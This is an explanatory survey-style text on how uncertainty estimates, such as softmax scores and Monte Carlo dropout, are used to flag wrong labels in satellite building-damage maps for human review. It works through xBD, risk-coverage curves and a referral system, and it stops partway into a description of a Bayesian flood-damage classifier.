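# Uncertainty estimates in building-damage mapping after disasters

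## Damage labels, predictive uncertainty and what flagging must achieve

A building damage map gives each building in a disaster area a class such as intact, damaged or destroyed. Relief organisations want these maps within hours of an earthquake, storm, wildfire or flood, before anyone has surveyed the ground. Most of the maps they receive still come from experts who interpret satellite images by eye. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as slow, costly and hard to scale when several disasters happen at once. Over the past decade researchers have therefore trained neural networks to map the damage.

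A damage classifier is a network that assigns a damage label to each building. Some of the labels are wrong, and the map doesn't show which. Many classifiers can also give a predictive uncertainty for each building, which should be higher where the label is more likely to be wrong. If it is, a few analysts can check only the most uncertain buildings. Flagging means marking a label for human review, or withholding it, because its uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

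### From image to label to decision

Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *HASTE*, describe a web platform from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab that produces damage maps, and its steps show what goes into a single label. The platform first joins the satellite images taken after the disaster into one picture of the area. It then fetches building footprints, the outlines of buildings on a map, from open collections. An analyst marks some patches of the picture as background, intact building or damaged building. A network trains on those patches and assigns one of the classes to every pixel of the scene. For each footprint the platform then computes a damage fraction:

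damage fraction = pixels in the footprint with the class "damaged" ÷ all valid pixels in the footprint

It repeats the sum with margins of 10 and 20 metres around the outline, because footprints are often slightly offset from the building in the image and rubble spills outwards. A threshold turns the fraction into a label. If 120 of a footprint's 400 pixels are classed as "damaged", the fraction is 0.3, and the building counts as damaged under a threshold of 0.2 and as intact under a threshold of 0.5. The fraction measures how much of the footprint is classed as damaged, not the probability that the building is damaged. The network may have given all 120 pixels a damage probability close to 1.

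Many of the strongest classifiers on public benchmarks compare images from before and after the disaster, so they work only where a usable earlier image exists. HASTE also offers a method that condenses the pixels of each building footprint into a list of numbers and fits a simple statistical model to a handful of buildings that the analyst has labelled. That model can score roughly 100,000 buildings a second on an ordinary laptop, so the speed of mapping now depends on human checking rather than computation.

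The finished map goes to people who decide where to send search-and-rescue teams, how much shelter to prepare and how to route aid. Robinson and colleagues list the American Red Cross, the World Food Programme and the United Nations' humanitarian office among the recipients. The same labelling error affects these decisions differently. A rescue team loses time if it is sent to an intact house labelled "destroyed", and it may never be sent to a collapsed house labelled "intact". Planning shelter for a whole district mostly requires the total number of destroyed houses, in which false alarms and misses partly cancel out.

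HASTE withholds a damage label and marks a building "unknown" where cloud hides it, the footprint is missing, or the image and footprint do not line up. This needs no uncertainty estimate from the network. Buildings that are clearly visible but that the classifier has labelled wrongly are harder to flag.

### xBD and the scales of damage

Most damage classifiers learn from xBD (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset of satellite images from 19 disasters. Annotators outlined buildings in the images taken before each disaster. The team laid those outlines over the images taken afterwards, and annotators rated each building's damage on the team's four-level Joint Damage Scale. After a round of review, experts from the California Air National Guard, NASA and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency checked random samples of the labels and found 2–3% of them wrong.

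| Level | What the annotators looked for | Outlines |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | No trace of water, burning or structural harm | 313,033 |
| Minor damage | Partial burning, missing roof elements, cracks, water around the building, volcanic flow nearby | 36,860 |
| Major damage | Partial collapse of a wall or roof, encroaching volcanic flow, water or mud on all sides | 29,904 |
| Destroyed | Scorched, fully collapsed, wholly or partly under water or mud, or gone | 31,560 |

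A further 14,011 outlines are labelled "unclassified", which brings the total to 425,368, exactly half of the 850,736 outlines usually cited for the dataset. The larger figure probably counts each building twice, once in the pre-disaster image and once in the post-disaster image. The official test set is consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues list 109,724 outlines in it, while *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) reports 53,850 labelled buildings, about half as many.

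The scale's wording makes minor and major damage hard to tell apart in floods. Water around a building means minor damage, while a building surrounded by water or mud has major damage, so two careful annotators could easily disagree about the same flooded house. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* also points out that these definitions make the neighbourhood part of the label, so a classifier can get flood labels right from the surroundings while learning little about buildings.

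About three quarters of the classified buildings in xBD have no damage, so plain accuracy is a poor measure. Gupta and colleagues note that a classifier that labelled every building "no damage" would be right 75% of the time. Its failure is clear from its sensitivity (the share of damaged buildings labelled damaged), which is zero, and its specificity (the share of intact buildings labelled intact), which is 100%.

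Researchers who work with xBD mostly report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the classifier found (for the class "damaged", recall is the same as sensitivity). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. For major damage, the first classifier that the makers of xBD trained had a precision of 0.73, so nearly three quarters of its "major damage" labels were right. But it found only about one in two hundred of the buildings with major damage, a recall of 0.005, which brought its F1 score down to 0.009. Later networks score much higher, but their headline figures can combine several F1 scores. The score in *BDANet* (2021), for example, is a weighted average of one F1 for finding the buildings and another for grading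 the damage, and the second is itself a harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the damage classes.

Operational services use coarser scales. An international working group on satellite emergency mapping recommends "destroyed", "damaged", "possibly damaged" and "no visible damage". In its on-demand maps, the European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service typically marks the first three with points and leaves the last unmarked. Cioppa and colleagues observe that a spot without a point may therefore be an intact building, open ground or a place that nobody examined. They also argue that "possibly damaged" expresses an annotator's uncertainty, not a physical state. The label is in effect a coarse flag that human mappers have used for years. They apply it when there is debris near a building or when the neighbouring house has been hit.

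The choice of damage scale also changes how many errors a flag can catch. Hertel, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *BayeSiamMTL*, merge minor and major damage into one class, and HASTE's tests on xBD separate only damaged from intact buildings. Labelling a building with minor damage as "major" is an error on the four-level scale but not on the other two. The shares of errors caught by different flags therefore cannot be compared if the flags were tested on different scales.

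### Four ways for one house to be uncertain

For example, a classifier might assign the label "no damage" to a one-storey house with a flat concrete roof on the edge of a flooded town.

Suppose first that the training images contain hardly any flat concrete roofs. The label a network gives a building with such a roof then depends on chance during training, and a second network trained on the same images might well give a different label. This uncertainty is called epistemic because it comes from what the model has not learned. Training on a few hundred more labelled buildings with flat concrete roofs would reduce it.

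Now suppose the training images contain plenty of flat roofs, but the flood water ends within a pixel of the wall. At half a metre per pixel, it is impossible to tell from the image whether water touches the house. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image itself, and training on another thousand similar images would not reduce it. A drone photograph or a visit could still resolve it. The distinction has some practical value for a response team, since labelling more buildings helps when the training images contain too few flat roofs, and getting a better picture helps when the image is ambiguous.

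The classifier gives its label for the house a probability of 80%. We cannot judge from one house whether that number is right. Calibration is the match between stated probability and actual frequency. If about eighty of a hundred labels given a probability of 80% turn out to be right, the classifier is well calibrated at that level.

Suppose, finally, that brown mud covers the whole roof, which counts as "destroyed" on the xBD scale. The classifier was trained on towns full of brown roofs, so it gives "no damage" a probability of 98%. Flagging misses this confident error, a wrong label assigned a high probability. To catch it, the analysts would have to lower the threshold until they were checking a large part of the town.

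Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested one score that the literature associates with epistemic uncertainty and one that it associates with aleatoric uncertainty. As theory predicts, the aleatoric score generally did better on images like the training images. But the epistemic score did not do better on unfamiliar images, as theory also predicts it should. A map layer labelled "epistemic uncertainty" may therefore measure much the same thing as one labelled "aleatoric uncertainty".

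Flagging needs probabilities that rank wrong labels below right ones, which is a different property from calibration. A classifier that is right 85% of the time and gives every label a probability of 85% is perfectly calibrated but useless for flagging, because no label stands out from any other. Another classifier might give every right label 99% and every wrong one 97%. Its probabilities are much too high for the wrong labels, yet a threshold at 98% separates right from wrong without error. Calibration matters to someone who takes the percentages at face value, or who adds them up to estimate how many buildings a storm destroyed.

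### The score that costs nothing

A classifier with four damage levels first produces four raw numbers for a building, one per level. The softmax function makes them positive and rescales them so that they sum to one:

p(level) = exp(raw number for that level) ÷ sum of exp(raw number) over all levels

If the classifier's raw numbers for the four levels from "no damage" to "destroyed" are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are roughly 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. The label is "no damage", and the simplest uncertainty score is 100% minus the highest probability, here 19%. This score needs no second network, retraining or repeated runs, because the classifier already computes these probabilities.

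Because the exponential is steep, raising the first raw number from 3 to 4 increases the highest probability from 81% to 92%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overconfidence in neural networks to this steepness. When given random noise, a network they had trained to read handwritten digits assigned its predicted digits an average probability of 91%. Another network, which sorted small photographs into ten categories and was wrong on about 5% of them, assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 80%.

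Yet the same experiments showed that wrong labels tend to get lower softmax probabilities than right ones. On those small photographs, a randomly chosen right label had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This measure is called the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). On a harder task with a hundred categories and 21% errors, the AUROC was 87%. The softmax probability is therefore useful for deciding which labels to check first, even though it is misleading if taken literally.

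Researchers have since proposed many replacements. Jaeger and colleagues compared a range of them on photographs of wildlife, tissue samples and everyday objects, some like the training images and some degraded or unfamiliar. None beat the softmax score across the whole range, though some did better on images of categories absent from training. Elsewhere, the best results often came from averaging softmax probabilities over 50 runs of the network with random units switched off, a form of Monte Carlo dropout. The test contained no disaster images, and damage maps might behave differently. Recent work such as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) still uses the softmax score, or a close stand-in for it, as the baseline. If an uncertainty method for damage maps has not been compared with that baseline, its extra computing time is not yet justified.

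Rounding can also distort the comparison. Computers store these probabilities with limited precision, so very confident outputs round to exactly 1 and become tied. With one accurate network, Jaeger and colleagues found that the AUROC of the softmax score was 95% at high precision, 86% at the usual setting and 69% when they stored the raw numbers in a compact format. A new method could therefore appear nine points better than the softmax baseline only because rounding had lowered the baseline's score.

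### What a flag has to achieve

Suppose a classifier has labelled 1,000 buildings and 150 of the labels are wrong. Analysts have time to check 200 labels, so they flag the 200 most uncertain and find that 90 are wrong.

| | Wrong label | Right label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Flagging catches 90 of the 150 errors, or 60%. Of the 200 flagged labels, 45% are wrong, so slightly more than half of the labels checked were already correct. Among the 800 unflagged labels, which nobody checks, 60 are wrong. That is an error rate of 7.5%, compared with 15% across all 1,000 labels.

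If the analysts had picked 200 buildings at random, they would have found about 30 errors, and the error rate among the rest would have stayed near 15%. Using the uncertainty score tripled the number of errors they found. A perfect score would have put all 150 errors among the 200 flagged buildings. A report that a flag "catches 60% of errors" must also give the number of buildings flagged, because flagging 600 at random would catch about 60% of errors too.

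The final map's error rate depends on what happens to the flagged labels. If the map omits the 200 flagged labels, it shows 800 buildings with 60 errors, or 7.5%. If analysts correct every error among the flagged labels, it shows all 1,000 buildings with the same 60 errors, or 6%. The 6% figure assumes that the analysts are always right.

Analysts make mistakes, and their time is limited. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) studied how 187 annotators, most of them high-school students, labelled building damage in images from drones, aircraft and satellites. For satellite images, the median time was about 1.7 seconds per building outline. At that pace, one person could check 200 flags in less than six minutes. Flagging every fifth building in a city of 100,000 buildings would mean about nine hours of continuous work, and probably more, because flagged buildings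 are scattered, while the annotators in the study worked through neighbouring buildings together. After a single reviewer had approved or corrected the satellite labels, a committee still changed 21% of them. The committee also worked from images and could be wrong, but the figure suggests that one quick review leaves many labels in doubt. If the analysts in the example correct only 70 of the 90 flagged errors, the map keeps 80 wrong labels instead of 60.

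The error rate also doesn't show which errors remain. It would be 7.5% whether the 60 errors that the flag missed were intact houses labelled "minor damage" or collapsed houses labelled "no damage". Hertel and colleagues warn that mistaken damage assessments can misdirect scarce resources, delay help and lead to deaths, and most of that harm would fall on people in the collapsed houses. A useful test of a flag therefore counts missed collapses separately.

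### The risk-coverage curve

The example fixed the number of flags at 200, but another team might have time for 50 checks or 500. The risk-coverage curve shows the outcome for every possible number. Coverage is the share of labels kept without review, and risk is the error rate among those labels. To draw the curve, one sorts the labels from least to most uncertain, keeps the first 10%, then the first 20% and so on, and plots the error rate at each step.

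In the example, the curve passes through 15% risk at full coverage and 7.5% risk at 80% coverage. A random score gives a flat line at 15%. A perfect score gives a curve that starts at 15% and reaches zero at 85% coverage, where all 150 errors have been removed. If the risk stays well above zero even when the map keeps only the most certain tenth of its labels, the map contains confident errors, which are wrong labels with very low uncertainty, and no practical threshold will remove them.

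Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. A lower area is better. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) notes that a random score has an area equal to the overall error rate, which is 15% here. A perfect score would have an area of about 1.2% rather than zero, because even the best ranking has to include the errors as coverage approaches 100%.

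The area combines how often the classifier is wrong with how well its uncertainty ranks the errors, and Jaeger and colleagues recommend it for that reason. Suppose a second classifier gets 200 of the same 1,000 labels wrong, and its 200 flags catch 130 of them. It leaves 70 wrong labels among the 800 that nobody checks, ten more than the first classifier, even though its flags catch a larger share of its errors (65% rather than 60%) and a larger share of its flags are errors (65% rather than 45%). Some of the errors it catches are ones the first classifier never made.

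Jaeger and colleagues found something like this when they tested a network extension trained to estimate how likely the network's label was to be right. Its developers had reported that it ranked errors better than dropout did on two standard sets of photographs. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but also found that dropout had made the classifier itself more accurate. On the harder of the two sets, the area under the risk-coverage curve was 6.7% for dropout, 7.0% for the plain softmax score and 7.3% for the extension. Artificially degrading the photographs raised all three to between 27% and 29%, a far larger change than switching methods produced.

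Summarizing the curve as a single area is a weakness for disaster work because it gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including those at which analysts would have to check nine buildings in ten. A team with time for 200 checks needs to know the curve's values near 80% coverage, where two scores with equal areas can differ considerably.

### Three claims to keep apart

Work on uncertain damage maps makes three claims, which often arrive together and need different evidence.

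One claim is that a method makes the classifier more accurate. Training a network to estimate its uncertainty can have this effect, as dropout did above. A higher F1 score on buildings kept out of training is enough to show the improvement. However, a classifier can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to find.

Another claim is that wrong predictions tend to have higher uncertainty than correct ones. The evidence for this is a risk-coverage curve, or the counts in the table above, compared with random checks and with the plain softmax score. Good calibration does not establish it, and neither does a coloured map on which the uncertain areas look plausible.

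The last claim is that people make better decisions when they see the uncertainty. Testing it requires an experiment, preferably with a deadline, that compares how many decisions people get right when they see the uncertainty with how many others get right without it. Measuring the classifier alone can't show this, because people could respond badly even to an excellent ranking. Rescue coordinators might treat every flagged building as probably intact and send their teams elsewhere, or check the flagged buildings first and run out of time before they reach a collapsed school that the classifier had labelled correctly.

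## Monte Carlo dropout and referral to experts: the first systems

Several of the first attempts to attach an uncertainty to damage labels used Monte Carlo dropout. The method runs one network many times with random units switched off and uses the spread of the results as the measure of uncertainty. According to *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), its advantage is that training stays the same, whereas Bayesian neural networks and ensembles of networks make training much more complex. Gal and Ghahramani gave the method its mathematical basis in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015). They also suggested passing a case to a human when the uncertainty is high, an approach that disaster researchers later adopted. Their examples were a post office sorting letters by zip code and a nuclear power plant.

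### From random passes to an uncertainty

Dropout began as a training technique that sets the outputs of a random share of the network's units to zero at each training step. This keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one unit and makes it less likely to memorise its training images. Engineers normally turn dropout off for prediction, so the same image always gets the same probabilities.

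Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. For one building, the procedure is:

1. Run the images through the network with a random set of units switched off, and record the probability of each damage level.
2. Repeat with a new random set each time, until there are T results.
3. Average the T results. The level with the highest average probability becomes the label.
4. Measure how far the T results lie apart, usually by their sample variance.

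variance = sum of (probability in each pass − average probability)² ÷ (T − 1)

Suppose five passes give damage probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 for one house. The average is 0.3, so the label is "intact", and the variance is 0.26 ÷ 4 = 0.065. If all five passes had given 0.3, the label would be the same and the variance would be zero.

Each random set of units acts as a slightly different network trained on the same images. Where the training images settle the answer, these variants should agree, and where they don't, the variants can drift apart. Gal and Ghahramani put this in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian prediction doesn't rely on one setting of the network's weights but averages over all settings, each counted by how probable the training data make it:

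p(label | image, training data) = ∫ p(label | image, weights) × p(weights | training data) d(weights)

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximates the second factor with a simpler distribution, in which random columns of the weight matrices are zero. Each pass through the network draws one sample from that distribution. Hertel and colleagues later chose instead to learn a distribution for the weights directly, through variational inference.

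One weakness of the approximation for flagging is that the spread depends partly on how many units an engineer chooses to drop and where. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on part of a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Hawaii and asked for a value far beyond it. With ordinary dropout, the network gave an implausible value and no indication of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout also gave an implausible value, but with a wide spread. For a network built from a different type of unit, they had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make the spread visible. A threshold on the spread that suits one damage classifier may therefore be useless for another.

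In *Deep Bayesian U-Nets for Efficient, Robust and Reliable Post-Disaster Damage Localization*, Liang and Sajedi (2020) trained 104 networks with different dropout rates, dropout placements and class weightings to measure how much these settings affect accuracy. Their data were simulated vibrations of a ten-storey concrete frame in earthquakes, not images. Accuracy, averaged over the damaged and undamaged classes, ranged from 89% to 97%. The best network dropped 40% of the units before every block of layers, while the worst dropped 5% in only one place.

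The number of passes matters too. Suppose a network with dropout has a one-in-five chance of labelling a house "damaged" on each pass. The chance that ten passes all give "intact" is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the prediction would look completely certain for roughly one such house in nine. With 20 passes, the chance falls to about 1%. Liang and Sajedi found little gain in accuracy beyond 100 passes, though more passes made the results more stable. Their computing time grew in proportion to the number of passes, from 0.63 milliseconds per earthquake for 10 passes to 6.29 for 100. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, so a team with enough hardware need not wait longer.

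### Two buildings with the same average

Variance measures only the disagreement between passes. Entropy can also capture the doubt within each pass:

entropy = − sum over damage levels of p × log₂(p)

If one level has all the probability, the entropy is zero. If "damaged" and "intact" have 50% each, it is one bit, the maximum for two classes. T passes give two different entropies, and the difference between them is a third quantity:

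- Total entropy is the entropy of the average probabilities.
- Expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the single passes. It serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty.
- Mutual information is total entropy minus expected entropy. It serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The first two buildings in this table have the same average damage probability, for opposite reasons.

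| Damage probability in ten passes | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 and 0.98 in turn | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits | 0.256 |
| 0.02 every time | 0.02 | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 0 | 0 |

For the first building, every pass gives even odds. The flood water may end within a pixel of the wall, in which case a sharper image would help. For the second, each pass gives one class a probability of 0.98, with an entropy of 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.14 bits, but the passes are split evenly between the two classes. More labelled buildings of that type would probably help.

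The labels for the first two buildings are as likely to be wrong as right, so an analyst should look at both. Total entropy ranks both highest, as does the plain softmax score when computed from the average probabilities. Variance and mutual information rank the first building lowest, tied with the third, for which every pass gives the same confident answer. A system that flags buildings by variance alone will therefore leave some of its most doubtful labels unchecked.

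If the third building has collapsed, its label is a confident error that none of the measures in the table will reveal. Monte Carlo dropout helps with confident errors only if some of the random variants disagree with the rest.

Early papers did not always separate these quantities. Sajedi and Liang (2020), in *Model Uncertainty Quantification for Reliable Deep Vision Structural Health Monitoring*, describe the entropy of the average as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The first building shows the problem, because it has the highest possible entropy even though its passes agree perfectly. *Deep few-shot learning for bi-temporal building change detection* (2021) applies Monte Carlo dropout to images of buildings from two dates and maps the total uncertainty. A response team can't tell from such a map whether it needs better pictures or more training examples.

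### Cracks, columns and drone footage

Structural engineers tried Monte Carlo dropout on close-up photographs before anyone built a referral system for damage maps. Sajedi and Liang trained a network to find cracks in 118 smartphone photographs of road surfaces. They ran 50 passes with half of the units dropped. In their preferred setting, the F1 score for cracks was 71%, compared with 66% for a network trained without dropout. Because the two networks also differed in training, the gain doesn't show how much the repeated passes contributed.

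They also report that uncertainty was high where the network mistook stains for cracks, so it could help flag those errors for review. For the cracks, they judged this from example images. But uncertainty was also high along the boundaries of cracks. If the same happens along the outlines of buildings, small houses will look more uncertain than large ones whether or not they are damaged. In a footprint of 10 by 10 pixels, 36% of the pixels lie on the edge, compared with about 10% in one of 40 by 40. A team that averages pixel uncertainty over each footprint would then use many of its checks on small intact houses.

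Pantoja, Fabris and Kleinhenz (2020), in *Adding Uncertanty to Convolutional Neural Networks to Automatically Identify Structural Damages*, also wanted to send uncertain photographs of earthquake damage to a human. But they doubted Monte Carlo dropout, citing a study that found it too crude an approximation to capture uncertainty in image data. Instead, they asked each expert who labelled the training photographs to say how sure they were, from "maybe" to "definitely", and measured how often that expert was right. Their method then widens and lowers the network's probability where the experts were unsure or unreliable.

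This addresses a source of error that dropout can't detect. If experts disagree about a type of damage but the training data contain only one label per photograph, the network may learn to predict that label confidently in every pass. However, the twelve photographs that Pantoja and colleagues use as their example all show the damage in question, so none of the labels are wrong and the example can't show whether wrong labels get a higher uncertainty than right ones.

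In *Bayesian Inference for Uncertainty-Aware Post-Disaster Damage Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence*, Cheng, Behzadan and Noshadravan (2021) applied Monte Carlo dropout to drone footage of an area hit by a hurricane. They trained and tested the network on damage scores from a crowd of volunteers or paid workers. The scores preserved the disagreement between people instead of reducing it to single values, so the network had to learn that disagreement too.

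Suppose seven of ten people see major damage on a house and three see minor damage. A network that has learned this well should give probabilities of 70% and 30% in every pass. The entropy split then gives an expected entropy of 0.88 bits and mutual information of zero. Training on a single majority label would push the network towards 100% for major damage and hide the disagreement.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that their network leads to more informed and reliable preliminary damage assessments. "Reliable" could refer to the accuracy of the labels or to the ranking of the errors, and "informed" is a claim about the inspectors who use the assessments. The abstract gives no numbers to support either claim, and it doesn't describe a comparison between inspectors who saw the uncertainty and inspectors who didn't.

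### A system that calls an expert

Bin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *An Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Decision Support System for Disaster Response*, describe a network that compares satellite images from before and after a disaster, finds the buildings and grades the damage of each pixel on the four xBD levels. A second stage uses the uncertainty to decide whether a human should review the result. They present uncertainty estimation as new to building damage assessment, although Cheng and colleagues had already tried it on drone footage.

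Bin and colleagues trained and tested the network on xBD. They ran it once without dropout and then with 10 or 20 dropout passes.

| Dropout passes | F1, finding buildings | F1, grading damage | Overall score | Seconds per image pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.860 | 0.678 | 0.733 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.687 | 0.740 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.853 | 0.692 | 0.740 | 0.080 |

The overall score is 30% of the first F1 plus 70% of the second. Ten passes raised it by 0.007 and twenty raised it no further, so Bin and colleagues chose ten. Among the damage levels, "destroyed" improved most, from 0.767 to 0.784, while minor damage hardly changed, from 0.503 to 0.506.

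A gain this small may not come from dropout. Dropout acts only in the part of the network that grades damage, so it should not change the score for finding buildings. Yet that score varies from 0.853 to 0.862 across the three rows, perhaps because each row comes from a separately trained network. This difference of 0.009 is larger than the overall gain. By comparison, a new way of combining the images from before and after the disaster raised the same system's overall score from 0.646 to 0.733.

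The position of the dropout also affects the uncertainty estimate. Bin and colleagues place it just before the last layer, so the features extracted by the earlier layers are identical in all ten passes. If those layers miss the mud on a roof, every pass lacks that information. Liang and Sajedi's most accurate networks used dropout throughout, but they worked with vibration data, so the result may not apply to satellite images.

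Speed was a main aim of Bin and colleagues' design. The winning entry in xView2, a public competition on the xBD data, combined 12 networks and scored 0.811, taking 0.384 seconds per image pair. BDANet scored 0.789 and took 0.174 seconds. For 1,000 image pairs, the winner would take about six and a half minutes, BDANet three minutes, and Bin and colleagues' system half a minute with ten passes. One quick annotator would need about six minutes to check 200 flagged buildings, so a relief team that plans to review labels anyway might prefer to wait for the more accurate classifier.

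### The referral rule

The second stage first checks whether the network has labelled any house in the area as damaged. If it has, the system sends headquarters and the rescue teams a request for a rescue plan. If not, the system compares the uncertainty of the houses with a threshold, "usually set as 0.5", and requests an expert review if the uncertainty is higher. The experts see the two original images, the damage labels and the uncertainty map on a web page, and answer questions on topics such as image quality and weather. Their answers go to the rescue team with the labels.

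Under this rule, false alarms never reach an expert, however uncertain they are. Giving priority to missed collapses is reasonable, since they are worse than wasted journeys. But in the first hours after an earthquake, the team sent to an intact house may be the only one within reach, and an expert could have prevented the journey by looking at the image for a few seconds. The rule also doesn't refer wrong damage levels to experts, such as a destroyed house labelled "minor damage", although Bin and colleagues describe the damage level as the basis for deciding which buildings come first.

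Suppose 150 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Sixty are damaged houses labelled "no damage", 50 are intact houses labelled as damaged, and 40 are damaged houses with the wrong damage level. Even if the uncertainty ranked the errors perfectly, the experts could see at most 60 of the 150, or 40%. In practice they would see fewer, because the rule, as Bin and colleagues describe it, is applied first to the whole area. If an image contains one collapsed house with a correct label and another labelled "no damage", the first triggers a rescue request, and the second is not referred to the experts however uncertain its label is.

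A small change would avoid most of this. The system could compare the uncertainty of every label with a threshold, and set a lower threshold for "no damage" than for the other levels. Experts would still give the most attention to missed collapses, but they would also review the most doubtful false alarms.

### A threshold that the variance cannot reach

Bin and colleagues define uncertainty as the sample variance of the network's output over T passes. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is largest when half of the passes give 0 and the other half give 1. With ten passes, the squared deviations from the mean then sum to 10 × 0.5² = 2.5, and dividing by 9 gives a maximum variance of 0.278. With twenty passes, the maximum is 0.263. The variance of one probability cannot exceed 0.5 however many passes are run, so the rule, taken literally, would never refer a case to an expert.

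Bin and colleagues present cases in which the uncertainty triggers a review, so the system must have used a different uncertainty measure or a different threshold. They don't describe rescaling the uncertainty or summing it over damage levels. The table shows what some plausible variants would do with ten passes and four damage levels.

| Number compared with 0.5 | Largest possible value | Consequence |
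|---|---|---|
| Variance of one level's probability | 0.28 | No referral, ever |
| Average of the variances of the four levels | 0.21 | No referral, ever |
| Standard deviation of one level's probability | 0.53 | Referral only if the passes contradict each other almost completely |
| Sum of the variances of the four levels | 0.82 | Referral only after strong disagreement |
| Variance rescaled so that the most uncertain pixel in each image gets 1 | 1 | At least one pixel above the threshold in every image |

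Under the standard deviation, the building that alternates between 0.02 and 0.98 reaches 0.506 and just qualifies for expert review. Under the sum, a house labelled "no damage" qualifies only if about four of ten passes give another damage level with near certainty. If only three passes do so, all for the same level, the sum is 0.47 and no expert sees the house. Rescaling each image can instead overstate uncertainty, because even a clear picture of an undamaged village would have a pixel with an uncertainty of 1. Whether the village went to an expert would then depend on how the system combines pixels into houses, which Bin and colleagues do not explain either.

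Variance also misses houses that the model is consistently unsure about, and changing the threshold would not fix this. A house with a 51% probability of "no damage" in every pass has a variance of zero, so the system would not refer it at any threshold above zero. The softmax score, which needs no extra computation, would give the same house an uncertainty of 49%. Bin and colleagues do not compare their variance with this score, so their results don't show that doubling the computing time produces better flags.

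### Four cases and no count

To test the referral stage, Bin and colleagues discuss four scenes.

The first scene is a clear image of undamaged buildings. The uncertainty is low, and the system correctly does not refer the image to an expert. In another scene, clouds cover the houses after the disaster. The network finds no damage, but the uncertainty rises sharply under the clouds, so the system refers the image to an expert. The houses were intact, so the expert would have confirmed a correct label.

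Two scenes are dark. In the first, the houses are small, and the uncertainty is high near the edge of the image. The network labels buildings there as destroyed, so the request goes to the rescue team without a review. The network's labels largely match the reference data. In the second, the network labels houses with major damage as undamaged, but a peak in the uncertainty triggers a review, and the expert can correct the mistake.

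Two of the four cases are referrals, and one of these catches an error. Bin and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often a referral would be useful in general. They don't report how many errors the rule caught or missed across xBD, or how many correct labels it sent to experts. The figures in their tables measure accuracy, speed, memory use and computational complexity, but not how well the uncertainty ranks the errors. They also don't report how often real reviewers using the web page corrected a wrong label.

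Both referrals involve a poor image, taken under cloud or in low light. Software can find such images without using the classifier's uncertainty, and HASTE, Microsoft's mapping platform, already marks buildings under cloud as "unknown". A damage classifier's uncertainty is useful if it also identifies wrong labels in sharp, well-lit images. Only one of the four cases shows such a scene, and its labels were correct.

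### What later systems changed

In later work, Cheng and colleagues replaced parts of this design, keeping the network's uncertainty estimates but giving the crowd a larger role. Their 2022 article presented an uncertainty-aware network for explainable damage assessment. A 2023 framework combined the network with crowdsourcing to reduce uncertainty in damage labels, and a 2024 method applied the same combination to estimating hurricane debris.

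*FADS-Fusion* (2026), a tool for assessing flood damage, instead estimates uncertainty by combining the outputs of several separately trained networks. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of pooling evidence that allows part of each source's support to remain undecided. Because the tool accepts any trained networks, a team can use it to add uncertainty estimates to classifiers that weren't designed to produce them.

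Hertel and colleagues learn distributions over the network's weights and use them to map the smallest and largest plausible extent of damage. A coordinator can plan shelter for a range of damage between those limits without first choosing a threshold such as 0.5. They also tested their network on several datasets, including images unlike its training data, whereas Bin and colleagues had used only xBD.

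## A Bayesian network tested on the Ahr valley floods

The floods of July 2021 killed 134 people in the Ahr valley in western Germany. The German Aerospace Center photographed the worst-hit stretch from the air. Hertel and colleagues, most of whom work there, used the images to test their damage classifier, BayeSiamMTL, on a disaster that was not in its training data. The classifier is a Bayesian network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The researchers used variational inference to learn the distributions because some of them had found, in earlier work on mapping water from radar images, that Monte Carlo dropout could be overconfident.

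In tests, BayeSiamMTL labelled the damage in the valley better than an ordinary network with the same layout. The tests do not show whether its uncertainty estimates can be used to identify wrong labels.

### Ordinary weights for buildings, distributions for damage

BayeSiamMTL labels a pair of images in four steps:

1. Two copies of one network, with identical weights, find the buildings in the images from before and after the disaster.
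2. A second part, the decoder, takes the compressed features from both copies and subtracts one set from the other, so it works on what has changed.
3. The decoder expands the differences to full image size and gives every pixel a probability for each of five classes: background, no visible damage, damaged, destroyed and invalid. "Invalid" is for places where shadow, blur or a slanted view makes the damage impossible to judge.
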